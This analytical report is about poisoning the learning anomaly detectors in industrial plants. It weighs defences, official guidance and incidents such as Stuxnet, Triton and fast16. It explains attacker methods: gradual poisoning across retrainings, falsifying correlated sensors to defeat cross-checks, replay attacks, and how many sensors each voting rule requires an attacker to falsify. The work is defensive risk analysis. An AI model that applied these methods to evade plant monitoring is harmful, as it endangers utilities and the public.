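Signatures offer much less protection once an attacker has reached the sensor. Kravchik and colleagues note that such an attacker could replace the sensor, reprogram it, influence it from outside, or send false data over its cable or wireless link. A signature stops false data on the link, and it stops a replacement sensor as long as the attacker can't extract the key from the original. However, a reprogrammed sensor can sign any reading its new program produces.

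An attacker can make a sensor send misleading data without reprogramming it. If someone holds a heater against a temperature probe, the probe correctly measures its own temperature, signs the result and sends it unaltered. The signature is valid even though the reading is not the temperature of the process.

Valid signatures don't make an archive clean either, because the readings from an unlabelled attack may all be authentic.

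Signing sensor readings can be difficult in an existing plant. EE World, a trade publication for electronics engineers, notes that sensors often have too little computing capacity for much built-in security. A gateway could sign the readings instead, but that protects them only after they reach it.

EE World recommends protecting the sensor itself with physical measures such as tamper switches and accelerometers. On a wired sensor, a resistor at the far end of the cable lets the control panel detect a cut wire or tampering. These devices may detect someone opening or moving a sensor, but probably not someone warming the air around a thermometer. A second thermometer some distance away would be more useful for that.

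### Newer defences that use machine learning

Adversarial training means training a model on examples of attacks so that it learns to withstand them. *Online AutoML*, from October 2026, tested it on five models that learn continuously from IoT network traffic. The defence copied each batch of training data, which might already be poisoned, applied the same kind of attack to the copy, and trained the model on both. The table gives F1 scores when the attacker changed the labels of none, 40% or all of the training data.

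| Model | None, undefended | None, defended | 40%, undefended | 40%, defended | All, undefended | All, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 0.914 | 0.006 | 0.914 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Leveraging bagging | 0.911 | 0.550 | 0.259 | 0.409 | 0.006 | 0.661 |
| Streaming random patches | 0.911 | 0.124 | 0.391 | 0.191 | 0.049 | 0.904 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.778 |
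| Adaptive random forest | 0.914 | 0.133 | 0.860 | 0.064 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The study presents 0.904 as its best score against changed labels, but the defence made four of the five models far worse when there was no attack, and four of them worse under the 40% attack. Switching it on as a precaution would usually have done more harm than the attack itself.

The odd pattern probably arises because the data had only two labels, normal and attack, as the scores suggest. The defence adds a copy of the data with every label switched. If the attacker has already switched every label, the copy has the correct labels, but if the original labels were correct, every label in the copy is wrong.

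The undefended scores aren't impressive either. About 94% of the test data belonged to one class, so a model that always predicted that class would have an F1 of 0.914. Several of the models may have learned only to predict that class.

The defence did less harm when the attacker added random noise to the data instead of changing labels, but it was also less necessary, because even with noise in all the training data, every undefended model scored at least as well as it had on clean data. With no attack, defending against noise raised the adaptive random forest's score from 0.914 to 0.952 and cut the Hoeffding tree's to 0.769. In all these tests, the defender trained on exactly the kind of attack that the attacker used, so the tests don't measure how well the defence would work against a different kind.

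Mithsara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems*, used large language models to screen training data. The data came from motion sensors in phones and watches and was labelled by activity, such as walking, sitting or jogging. The attacker changed the labels but not the readings. The researchers gave a language model a short stretch of readings with its label, told it to act as an expert and reason step by step, and asked whether the label was false and what the correct label should be.

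Researchers tested whether ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini could detect and correct false activity labels. In one test, they gave the models no examples and 14 recordings in which they had swapped the labels of similar activities, such as sitting and standing. ChatGPT-4 flagged all 14 and supplied the right label for 13, while ChatGPT-3.5 missed three. When the prompt included three examples of each activity, all three models flagged and corrected every false label.

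These perfect scores don't measure false alarms, because the researchers tested only poisoned samples. A program that called every label false would also have scored perfectly. The corrections are better evidence, since the models had to identify the actual activity from the readings. The attacker didn't adapt to the screening, for instance by altering the readings to fit the false label.

Screening by a remote language model also takes time and sends plant data to another company. With one reading a second and 100 readings in each prompt, a day's data would need 864 prompts. Mithsara and colleagues calculate the chance that an outsider intercepts at least one of m prompts as:

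1 − (1 − p)^m

where p is the chance of intercepting any single prompt. If p were one in ten thousand, the chance over a day would be about 8%. The delay matters little for data that engineers will use at the next monthly retraining, but it would matter for live readings.

It's also unclear how well the method would apply to a water works. A tank level usually has no label to compare it with, so the language model would have to check the level against the flows and the pump state. The tank balance makes the same check with one subtraction and one division.

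Graph autoencoders build the plant's layout into the detector. They represent sensors as points in a graph, linked along the pipes or power lines, and reconstruct each reading partly from those of its neighbours. To make the autoencoder resist poisoning, designers can corrupt some of the training readings and train it to recover the originals, so that it relies less on any one sensor. But if an attacker has already falsified the originals, the autoencoder learns to reproduce the false values. A fair test would also let the attacker falsify neighbouring sensors together, such as those for the level and outflow of the example tank, because an attacker who knew about the defence would do so.

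## Fail-safes, human oversight and official guidance

None of these methods catches every false reading. Once poisoned data has misled a model, the harm depends on what in the plant can act without that model, such as a safety system with its own sensors or an operator who can run the pumps by hand.

### Safety systems and sensor voting

Engineers set the limits of an independent safety system from physical facts, such as the pressure a vessel can withstand. The system doesn't learn from plant data, so corrupting the historian or retraining the anomaly detector doesn't change when it acts. An attacker would have to falsify the safety sensors' readings or break into the safety controller, as the Triton malware attackers did in 2017.

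Many hazardous plants measure the same quantity with three safety sensors and shut down only if at least two read above the limit. Suppose the limit is a pressure of 30 and the true pressure is 27. If one sensor wrongly reads 31, the plant keeps running because the other two still read below the limit. If the true pressure rises to 33 while one sensor is stuck at 27, the other two still trigger a shutdown.

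Suppose each sensor has a probability p of missing a dangerous pressure, and the sensors fail independently. The probability that at least two miss it is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is 1%, the result is about 0.03%, so the system would miss about one dangerous event in 3,400, compared with one in 100 for a single sensor. The same formula gives the chance of a needless shutdown if p is the probability that a sensor wrongly reads high.

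In a deliberate attack, the number of sensors the attacker has to falsify matters more than these probabilities. If a plant has n sensors and shuts down when m of them indicate danger, the attacker must falsify m sensors to force a needless shutdown and n − m + 1 to prevent a necessary one.

| Votes needed to stop the plant | Sensors to falsify to force a shutdown | Sensors to falsify to prevent one |
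|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 of 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |

The two numbers in each row add up to one more than the number of sensors, so with a fixed number of sensors, any voting rule that makes a shutdown harder to prevent also makes it easier to force. Two out of three is the only rule in the table that requires two false sensors to force a shutdown and two to prevent one.

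Voting among three sensors protects less when one is out of service. The plant then has to use either one-out-of-two voting, in which a single false reading can force a shutdown, or two-out-of-two voting, in which a single false reading can prevent one.

A larger weakness is that an attacker's successes are rarely independent. Suppose a system takes a majority vote among three sensors, and an attacker has a 10% chance of getting into any one of them. If the three attempts were independent, the chance of getting into at least two would be 2.8%. But if all three sensors accept the same maintenance password, or install the same corrupted update from their supplier, an attacker who gets into one gets into all of them. The chance is then 10%, the same as for a single sensor, so voting adds no protection. Placing the sensors in the same location has a similar effect.

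Operators can reduce this risk by varying sensor types, suppliers and locations. A tank might have a pressure sensor at the bottom, a radar gauge at the top and a float switch on the wall. This variety costs more in spare parts and training. The instruments also respond differently to foam or temperature, so their readings differ more often when nothing is wrong.

### When a shutdown is what the attacker wants

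For the most part, stopping a chemical reactor makes it safe, and safety engineers usually assume the same of other plants. But when a water works stops, its customers eventually lose their water. An operator who stops the process whenever the data look doubtful avoids damage, but also lets anyone who can make the data look doubtful interrupt the service.

ISAGCA's *Zero Trust Outcomes Using ISA/IEC 62443 Standards* (2024), a paper from the International Society of Automation's cybersecurity alliance, notes that losing network communications could by itself trigger a fail-safe stop. It advises operators to decide in advance how far their equipment can keep working with reduced capabilities. Under the ISA/IEC 62443 standards, security measures must not harm a plant's essential functions unless a risk assessment supports it. Those functions include the safety system, control of the process,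 and the operator's ability to see and operate the equipment. This rule would make it hard to justify an anomaly detector that stopped the pumps at every alert.

A simple calculation shows the trade-off. Let q be the chance that doubtful data accompany a real danger, D the cost of the resulting damage and S the cost of a shutdown. On average, stopping is cheaper than carrying on if:

q × D > S

If damage would cost $5 million and a shutdown $50,000, the operator should stop whenever q is above 1%. But an attacker who could make the data look doubtful once a week would then force weekly shutdowns, costing the plant $2.6 million a year without damaging anything.

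If the operator can instead switch to conventional or manual control for $2,000 each time, and this prevents damage as reliably as a shutdown, switching is worthwhile whenever q is above 0.04%. The same weekly attack then costs the operator $104,000 a year. The operator can therefore respond to much weaker warning signs, and the attacker achieves much less by causing them.

The calculation holds only if the fallback doesn't depend on whatever the attacker falsified. A conventional controller has no learned weights, so a poisoned training file doesn't affect it. But if LIT-101 reports a false low level, the conventional controller will overfill the tank just as an AI controller would. An operator working from the same screen would do no better without a gauge on the tank or a colleague who can go and look.

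The plant also needs a reliable signal for when to return to non-AI systems. CISA and its partner agencies recommend defining thresholds for this, such as a model's performance dropping too far. A performance threshold suits a model that gets worse in general, but it would probably fail in a case like Nijsse and colleagues' experiment, where poisoning hid a few chosen attacks and left the overall score almost unchanged. A physical check, such as the tank's water balance, would be a better trigger there.

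### The December 2025 guidance

The guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary. Much of it would limit the harm from poisoned data, even where the agencies were addressing other problems.

On data assurance, they advise operators to know where their training data is stored, keep it under their own control, and manage who can view or change it. Operators should also find out how AI suppliers use that data, especially through remote, cloud or offshore access. An intruder with a stolen supplier account would then have fewer ways to alter it.

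The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system, so the system doesn't need standing access to the plant's network. With this design, an attacker who takes over a cloud analysis platform can't use its connection to reach the controllers. The AI system still receives false readings along with true ones, though, and a person at the plant can act on a bad recommendation based on them.

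Where AI controls equipment directly, the agencies want operators to limit what it can do without human approval, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. If a model changes the control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors to decide when a person must step in.

Human approval depends on the approver's information, so an operator who relies on the same false tank level as the model will probably agree with its recommendation. The agencies' section on training offers a partial solution, which is to teach staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature, voltage or their own senses. The agencies mean this to prevent overreliance on AI, but it may be their most useful advice against falsified data.

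They also want every AI-enabled process to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Incident response plans should explain how to bypass or replace a failed AI system, and supplier contracts should let the operator switch AI features off.

The agencies' firmest warning is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because these models can invent plausible but false information. The warning isn't about poisoning, and it doesn't imply that other kinds of model are safe for making such decisions.

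The guidance mentions data poisoning only twice in 25 pages. One passage tells operators to protect their data against it, and the other gives it as an example of a threat to include in their planning. Neither explains how gradual poisoning works or how to screen new readings before retraining. The second passage also recommends continuously updating models with new plant data, and gradual poisoning relies on such updates.

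The agencies also expect that, as operators gain experience, software safety thresholds can move from fixed set points to anomaly detection. This could make matters worse, because an attacker may be able to retrain an anomaly detector, which is impossible with a fixed set point. Operators who adopt learned thresholds would be wise to keep the fixed ones as well.

### How much control AI systems already have

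Many operators don't know whether their AI systems can change anything in the plant. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports on a SANS survey in which 37% of organisations were using or piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Among the systems already in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to the control system, mostly through a cloud connection. Respondents weren't sure whether another 26% could do so. Separate companies often provide the AI platform, the cloud hosting and the automation system, and none of them documents what the combined system can do.

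In a survey sponsored by two security companies, only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continued operation (Nozomi Networks, *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment*, 2026). Without this mapping, an operator can't know where human approval is needed.

In his SANS report, Michael Hoffman recommends placing checks between the AI system and the controller. The checks should reject set points outside the equipment's limits, restrict how fast a value can change, flag values outside the normal range, and require a person to approve safety-related changes. If a poisoned model sends a command to raise a tank's target level from 50 to 60 and the equipment limit is 55, the check rejects it. If the controller then keeps its last accepted target instead of shutting down, the attacker causes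 neither an overflow nor an interruption. A target of 54 would still be within the equipment limit, but a limit on the rate of change would give operators time to notice it.

### What the guidance on AI data adds

*AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies issued in May 2025, covers training data in more detail. It recommends keeping a signed record of where data came from and every later change, with entries that can be added but not edited or deleted. Anyone who revises the data should sign the new version. Engineers should check the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, abandon the run and audit the whole database.

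Like signed sensor readings, these steps would expose later changes to data in the historian, but not a value that was already false at the sensor.

The agencies' advice on spotting poisoned data is weaker for industrial use. They suggest running anomaly detection on the data before training and removing anything suspicious, but gradual poisoning is designed to pass that kind of check.

The agencies also suggest a rule of thumb that slow changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be poisoning. The toy attack on the tank detector moved the learned mean by only 0.5 at each retraining, so an operator following this rule would have called it drift. The operator could also mistake drift for an attack, since one of the agencies' examples of drift is a change of units from miles to kilometres, which would alter the data overnight. Looking for a physical cause is more reliable.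 A clogging filter, for instance, should also affect the pressure on either side of it.

Much of the remaining advice concerns very large collections of web pages and images. An attacker can poison some of these for as little as $60 by buying expired domains that the collection still points to. This attack has little relevance to water-level readings, but the advice to verify and sign outside data on arrival suits the weather data used in load forecasting.

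### Separating networks with ISA/IEC 62443

The ISA/IEC 62443 standards are the main industrial method for keeping intruders away from sensors, controllers and stored records. In the part on risk assessment, ISA (2020) writes that there is "no simple recipe" for securing a control system, because plants face different threats and tolerate different risks. That part requires the operator to define the system, divide it into zones and conduits, assess the risk and set a target security level for each, and document the resulting requirements.

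At a water works, LIT-101 and its controller might form one zone and the safety system another. ISAGCA's paper places the historian in or just below a buffer network between the plant and the business offices. Control equipment shouldn't connect directly to the cloud, and a separate device in the buffer network should handle that traffic. The paper notes that safety systems may need physically separate equipment, not just separate network settings.

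These measures are most useful against an attacker who starts in the office network and wants to alter the data in the historian. Their usefulness depends on the target security level. If an operator treats the training archive as ordinary business data and gives it a low target, an intruder may find it easier to corrupt the detector than to reach any sensor.

Sensors are harder to protect. ISAGCA's paper says that an attacker who controls a field device, or its communications, could force the inputs the controller acts on. Encryption can be too demanding for such small devices, so the paper suggests unencrypted messages that the receiver can check for tampering. As with Reynolds's argument, this protects the reading in transit but does not ensure that it was accurate when sent. ISAGCA's *How to Define Zones and Conduits* warns that segmentation is necessary but not sufficient.

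John Strand, owner of the security company Black Hills Information Security, says in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) that operators can't isolate some old systems from the rest of the network without serious operational problems. He thinks most official recommendations are good advice, but that the people who write them often don't understand what plants with such systems look like.

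### Can people run the plant without it?

Official advice to fall back on manual control works only if somebody can still operate the plant manually. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report from the industry group Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, cites a finding that only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours.

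SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could keep producing safely for more than 48 hours in manual mode, without central supervisory control. Christopher's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026) reports the survey, and Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) gives the fuller breakdown, in which 15% said yes, 34% said they were partially capable and 40% didn't know. The survey therefore doesn't show that 85% of plants would fail. The 40% who didn't know are the more worrying result, because an operator who has never tried manual control can't count on it in an emergency.

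Security chiefs were far more confident. All of those surveyed expected their plants to survive a complete compromise of the business network. Of these, 38% expected to run indefinitely on isolated industrial systems, and 62% expected to use manual controls temporarily. Their sample was smaller, and the two groups answered different questions. Those who answered "temporarily" may have meant less than 48 hours, so the two groups' answers may conflict less than they appear to.

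Duration probably explains another apparent contradiction. *Critical Cybersecurity for Safer Water Management* (Parsons, 2025) reports a survey of water utilities in which 61% had tested manual operation and confirmed that they could do it. The question did not specify for how long. Staff may be able to turn valves by hand for one shift but not for a week, because they need sleep and someone has to visit every remote pumping station.

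The 48-hour test is harsher than most poisoning cases would require. Operators who switch off a poisoned maintenance model or anomaly detector still have their screens and ordinary controllers. They have to run the plant manually when they can't trust the sensors or the supervisory system either. That might last longer than two days, because they would have to find every falsified sensor and work out which stored records were still clean.

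Much of the ability to do this depends on a few people. In the SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk. CISA and its partners warn that relying on AI may also erode manual skills, so the longer a plant uses its models, the less able it could become to work without them.

Security leaders said they required plant managers and frontline engineers and operators in 58% of their exercises, compared with 83% for the business network's security staff. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports that SANS recommends testing these plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand. To prepare for poisoned data, an exercise could begin with a believable but false tank level on the control-room screen and leave the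 operators to discover the real one.

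## What real incidents show about attackers' choices

Attackers have already put false values on real control-room screens, but as of early December 2026, no public report seems to confirm that anyone has poisoned an infrastructure operator's model through its sensors. Kaspersky ICS CERT counted 163 industrial incidents that victims publicly confirmed in the second quarter of 2026. The cases it describes in detail include ransomware, altered equipment settings and false fuel levels, but no corrupted training data. Waterfall Security Solutions counted 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget. The two security vendors' counts aren't comparable, because Kaspersky's includes attacks that affected only office computers.

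### Why a case could go unnoticed

To confirm a poisoning, investigators would have to find the false records and then show that a model trained without them would have caught the attack. They would need a trusted copy of the data and an old version of the model, so an operator who overwrites both at each retraining destroys the evidence. A single missed attack is weak evidence of poisoning, since even the best detector in the SWaT benchmark missed a fifth of the attack readings after training on clean data.

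Many operators couldn't look for the tampering. According to Dragos' *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026), only a small number of industrial networks have enough monitoring to detect intruders before they affect operations, though Dragos sells such monitoring and has an interest in saying this. Public disclosure can also be slow. Officials in Sweden and Poland waited until April and May 2026 to describe 2025 attacks on a power plant and five waterworks.

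Attackers may also have poisoned some training data by accident. According to Kaspersky ICS CERT, the FBI found that intruders in US water, energy and government facilities had altered the data on operators' displays in a campaign that began by March 2026. If a plant's historian stored the altered data and engineers later trained a detector on it, the attackers would have poisoned the detector without planning to. Nothing public suggests that this happened, but plants may not have checked for it.

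Sabotage can also stay hidden for years. Someone uploaded part of fast16, a sabotage program from 2005, to a public malware-scanning service nearly a decade ago, but SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) was the first report to explain what the program did. Even then, only one of the service's scanners flagged the file.

None of this is evidence that hidden cases exist. A simpler explanation for the lack of known cases is that attackers have had few targets, because many plants don't yet rely on a learning model for anything an attacker would want to disrupt. The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence of how attackers will behave once such models are common, and their behaviour in related attacks is a better guide.

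### Stuxnet's recorded readings

The best-known use of false sensor data for sabotage is the Stuxnet attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs the attack from the code and photographs of the plant. The centrifuges at Natanz broke down often, so Iran had built a protection system that closed valves around a failing machine and released the excess pressure. An early version of Stuxnet, submitted to a malware-scanning service in 2007, took over this system's controllers, each of which could manage up to 984 centrifuges. It was designed to raise the gas pressure until the rotors failed.

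Before the attack, the malware recorded 21 seconds of normal readings from the protection system's sensors, according to Threatpost. It then played them back in a loop, so the operators' screens and any alarm software showed a healthy process.

Stuxnet used a replay attack, and no learning model was involved. A detector that got its data from the same controller would have received only the replayed readings, so an attacker with this much control has little need to poison the detector. Real sensor noise never repeats exactly, so a program comparing the readings with those from a few minutes earlier would have found Stuxnet's 21-second loop. A longer recording would be harder to spot.

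The attackers' second version altered the speed of the rotors instead, and Langner judges it about ten times simpler than the first. It was also easier to notice, and Langner speculates that by then the attackers no longer cared much about discovery. If so, even a team capable of the most elaborate sabotage then known came to prefer a simpler method.

It is unclear how well either version worked. Langner points out that nobody knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the troubles inspectors reported at Natanz in 2009 could have had another cause. The plant's screens routinely showed failed centrifuges, including in official press photographs from 2008. Sabotage is easier to hide in a plant where equipment often fails, and it would also be easier to hide in a water works with unreliable pumps and a detector that often misses faults.

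### Shutdowns caused by tampering, missing data and a false alarm

In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to reprogram them using malware now known as Triton. The controllers contain redundant processors that check one another. When a check failed, the controllers shut the plant down. Investigators thought the attackers had probably not meant to cause the shutdown, which led to the discovery of the intrusion.

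Triton weakens the engineers' most reassuring argument, that an independent safety system will work when everything else has failed, because some attackers will target that system directly. The fail-safe design still worked as intended, although the plant lost production. The intruders changed software, not sensor readings, so Triton is not a precedent for data poisoning. It does show that an attacker with this much access can stop a plant by accident, without corrupting a model.

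A software update, not an attacker, shut down Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia on 7 March 2008, according to a Washington Post account reproduced by Control Global. The update, installed on a computer in the business network, was meant to synchronise data with a control system. When the computer restarted, it reset the control system's data, and safety systems reportedly wrongly registered the missing data as a drop in cooling water. The unit stayed offline for 48 hours, according to the copy of the account on the Information Security News mailing list.

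The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) doesn't fit the last part of that story, because it describes a real fall in the water level. The reactor lost its feedwater supply and shut down automatically when the level reached 3 inches above the instrument's zero mark. The level kept falling to about 60 inches below zero, still some 90 inches above the top of the fuel, before emergency systems restored it.

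The plant's staff were still investigating when they filed the notice, so it neither confirms nor rules out the software update as the cause. The two accounts could both be true if the lost data first disrupted the feedwater supply and the safety system then reacted to a real shortage. Hatch would then resemble the simulated shutdowns in which bad data drove a process to a real limit, rather than a case where a safety system stopped a healthy reactor because of false data.

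In the closest recent case of a deliberate false signal triggering a fail-safe response, a student in Taiwan broadcast a false general alarm over a high-speed rail line's radio system in April 2026, and four trains made emergency stops. Kaspersky ICS CERT reports that the delay lasted 48 minutes. The railway found in its logs that the signal came from a device that wasn't on duty, and police arrested the student. The method was quick and needed no knowledge of any model, but it was easy to recognise as an attack.

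### The precedent of fast16

Of the known cases, fast16 comes closest to the aim of data poisoning, which is to make people trust a wrong result. It altered engineering programs rather than machinery, changing their code as a computer loaded them so that their calculations came out slightly wrong. SentinelLABS searched a large collection of software from the period and found fewer than ten files that matched two or more of fast16's 101 rules for choosing and changing code. The matching files were specialised tools for fields such as civil engineering and physics.

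Symantec later found an even narrower target, according to a summary by Kaspersky ICS CERT. The fast16 malware acted only in simulations of explosions and compression, and only when a material's density exceeded 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which uranium reaches when a nuclear weapon compresses it. It then lowered the calculated pressures. Like a backdoor in a poisoned model, it left the results of all other simulations correct, so ordinary tests of the program would have found nothing wrong.

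The similarity is limited, because fast16 changed a program's arithmetic rather than a model's training data, and it didn't involve sensors. But a model trained on the corrupted simulations would have been poisoned. That possibility is more relevant today because engineers often train models on simulated faults when they have too few real ones.

SentinelLABS notes that an engineer could have exposed the sabotage by repeating a calculation on a separate system. The attackers seem to have anticipated this, because the malware spread to other computers on the same network, where it would have produced the same wrong answer. An attacker who falsifies a tank's level and outflow together defeats a comparison between them in the same way. In both cases, the check works only if the attacker cannot reach the second source.

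Kaspersky ICS CERT thinks someone actually used fast16, because its developers kept adding support for other versions of the target programs. The damage it did is unknown.

### Is knowledge of the plant the bottleneck?

Kaspersky's second-quarter review describes two attacks on Israeli targets that seem to show how much an attacker's knowledge of the plant matters. One came from Cyber Isnaad Front, a group that the security company Profero describes as directed by the Iranian state. At a food producer, the attacker forced refrigeration valves to stay open, which flooded the compressors with liquid carbon dioxide and destroyed them. The attacker also locked the operators out of the central controller. Engineers had to install compressors of a different type and rework the system around them, which took most of a week.

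In another of the group's attacks, the intruder changed the refrigeration settings along with the protection thresholds and alarm limits, which could have spoiled the products without setting off an alarm. An intruder who can rewrite a controller's alarm limit achieves immediately what gradual poisoning may need several retrainings to do. But the change is much easier to see than a shifted boundary inside a neural network would be, because it is visible to anyone who opens the settings. Kaspersky's account implies that staff did notice the change in this attack.

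The other case is ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. The Hacker News (2026) reports that its first known sample dates from 29 June 2025, five days after a war between Israel and Iran ended. The malware never got as far as sabotage, because a faulty check of whether the computer was in Israel made it delete itself. The part meant to raise chlorine levels only added a block of text to a settings file, and much of the code for communicating with controllers was missing.

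ZionSiphon, the malware that deleted itself, is a poor example for Help Net Security's argument that knowledge of the machinery explains the whole difference between that failure and the ruined compressors. A programming error stopped ZionSiphon, and no knowledge of desalination would have prevented it. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* finds "a structured conceptual model of water treatment" in the malware, along with the names of several Israeli plants and a detailed vocabulary for reverse osmosis, chlorine dosing and salinity. Sivesind (2026), in *ZionSiphon*, adds that the sample may have been an unfinished development version, in which case the argument compares a completed attack with an unfinished one.

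The missing controller code fits the argument better. Someone can know that a plant adds chlorine without knowing which command would add too much, or what would stop it. The refrigeration attack, Stuxnet and fast16 also support a narrower version of the claim, that damaging a chosen machine or process takes knowledge of how it works. Interrupting a service often takes no such knowledge. The attackers apparently needed to know nothing about water treatment when their ransomware forced staff at a water plant in Minot, North Dakota, to work manually for about 16 hours in March 2026. The city said the water stayed safe throughout.

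Hiding physical damage by poisoning a detector would take knowledge of both the process and the model that monitors it.

### Attackers who study control loops

Several groups seem willing to do at least the first half of that work. Dragos (2026) reports that the group Kamacite systematically mapped control loops across US infrastructure throughout 2025, and that Electrum attacked small, scattered energy installations in Poland. Another group, Voltzite, manipulated engineering workstations in US energy and pipeline networks to learn which operating conditions would trigger a shutdown. Dragos counts 26 groups that now target industrial systems, three of them new in 2025 (cited in SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*).

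These are one vendor's findings, and outsiders can't easily check them. If they are right, the attackers are collecting much of what they would need for false data injection. A map of a control loop shows which sensor a controller responds to and which valve it moves. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* reports that the groups have also taken configuration and alarm files. Those files may contain the limits at which a plant shuts down.

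Files like these would be less helpful for poisoning because they wouldn't normally include a detector's weights, threshold or retraining schedule, particularly if a separate company runs the detector. Nothing in Dragos' public summaries suggests that the groups have looked for this information. An intruder who can already trigger a shutdown by pushing one measurement past its limit may not need it.

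Most of the probing that the security company Cato Networks recorded between September and November 2025 was aimed at gathering information. It counted more than 235,000 attempts to read data from internet-connected controllers and just over 3,000 attempts to change it. The attempts to change data all came from one address. Much of the probing was probably automatic.

### What AI changes

Langner predicted in 2013 that attackers would eventually package the hard parts of industrial sabotage into easy tools, and that the skill needed would then "drop dramatically" (Dark Reading, *Stuxnet's Earlier Version Much More Powerful And Dangerous, New Analysis Finds*). For over a decade, physical attacks remained rare and mostly clumsy. AI makes his prediction more plausible, because attackers can use a general model to learn how an unfamiliar plant works, even if nobody has built a tool for it.

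In the intrusion at Monterrey's water utility, the attacker was looking for data to steal and apparently had no interest in the plant until the AI model Claude identified the industrial gateway. The attacker failed to breach the gateway, so the model's main effect was on the choice of target. That could matter a great deal if ordinary data thieves start receiving the same suggestion in every utility they enter.

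*How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) collects the views of several security specialists, most of whom work for companies that sell protection. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security argues that developing an attack that would work against only one organisation used to make little sense, but may now take "$3 and three minutes with an LLM". The figure is illustrative, but the argument applies well to poisoning because poisoned data has to suit one particular detector in one particular plant.

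Doc McConnell of Finite State, a former branch chief at CISA, emphasises instead that AI lets attackers carry out ordinary attacks faster and in greater numbers. He says that much of what attackers do in industrial systems requires no new techniques. If AI also makes stolen passwords and exposed controllers easier to exploit, poisoning is still not the better choice for attackers, even though it has become easier.

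AI also supplies general technical knowledge more readily than details of a particular plant. Textbooks and published papers explain how a refrigeration cycle works and how to calculate poisoned data for an autoencoder, but they don't give the settings of one plant's detector or the quirks of its pumps. An attacker has to steal that information or observe it over time, as the intruders who copied project files from US controllers had begun to do. A capable model could then help interpret the stolen files, so patient spying combined with AI deserves more concern than either alone.

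### Why most attackers would choose something quicker

An attacker who can falsify a sensor's readings can usually cause harm immediately. The table compares these faster attacks with the main reason for choosing poisoning instead.

| What the attacker can change | Faster option | Reason to poison a model instead |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | report a false value and let the controller act on it | the detector would raise an alert before any harm was done |
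| The controller | change its commands or alarm limits, and replay normal readings | the detector uses other sensors that the attacker can't falsify or replay |
| The historian | steal, delete or encrypt the records | the attacker expects to lose access before the planned attack |
| An outside weather feed | send a false forecast today | the attacker wants the errors to continue after losing access |

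Time is a further cost. Suppose, with an invented figure, that an intruder runs a 5% risk of discovery each week. The chance of remaining undiscovered for n weekly retrainings is:

0.95ⁿ

If the model is retrained weekly and the attacker runs a 5% risk of detection each week, the chance of staying undetected is 95% for one retraining. It falls to about 14% for 39 retrainings, the number needed to hide the hardest SWaT attack that interpolation could conceal. If the plant has little monitoring and the weekly risk is only 1%, the chance over 39 weeks rises to about 68%. Long poisoning campaigns are therefore plausible mainly in poorly monitored plants, which would also be the easiest to attack by simpler means.

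States have the strongest motive to accept the delay. But according to TechTarget, even states probably hold back from physical attacks because the victim could respond in kind. Sabotage that looks like a worn pump and an unreliable detector would lower that risk. Stuxnet's first version and fast16 both relied on victims blaming ordinary failures, so some governments have evidently thought the wait worthwhile. Both operations, however, concerned nuclear programmes, where a state might spend years on one target, and a town's water supply would rarely justify the same effort.

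For now, deliberate poisoning through a plant's sensors looks unlikely at any given site, and ransomware or direct tampering with a controller looks far more likely. Poisoning would become more likely if operators replaced fixed alarm limits with learned ones or let a detector stop equipment automatically, because corrupting the model could then be quicker than the other attacks.
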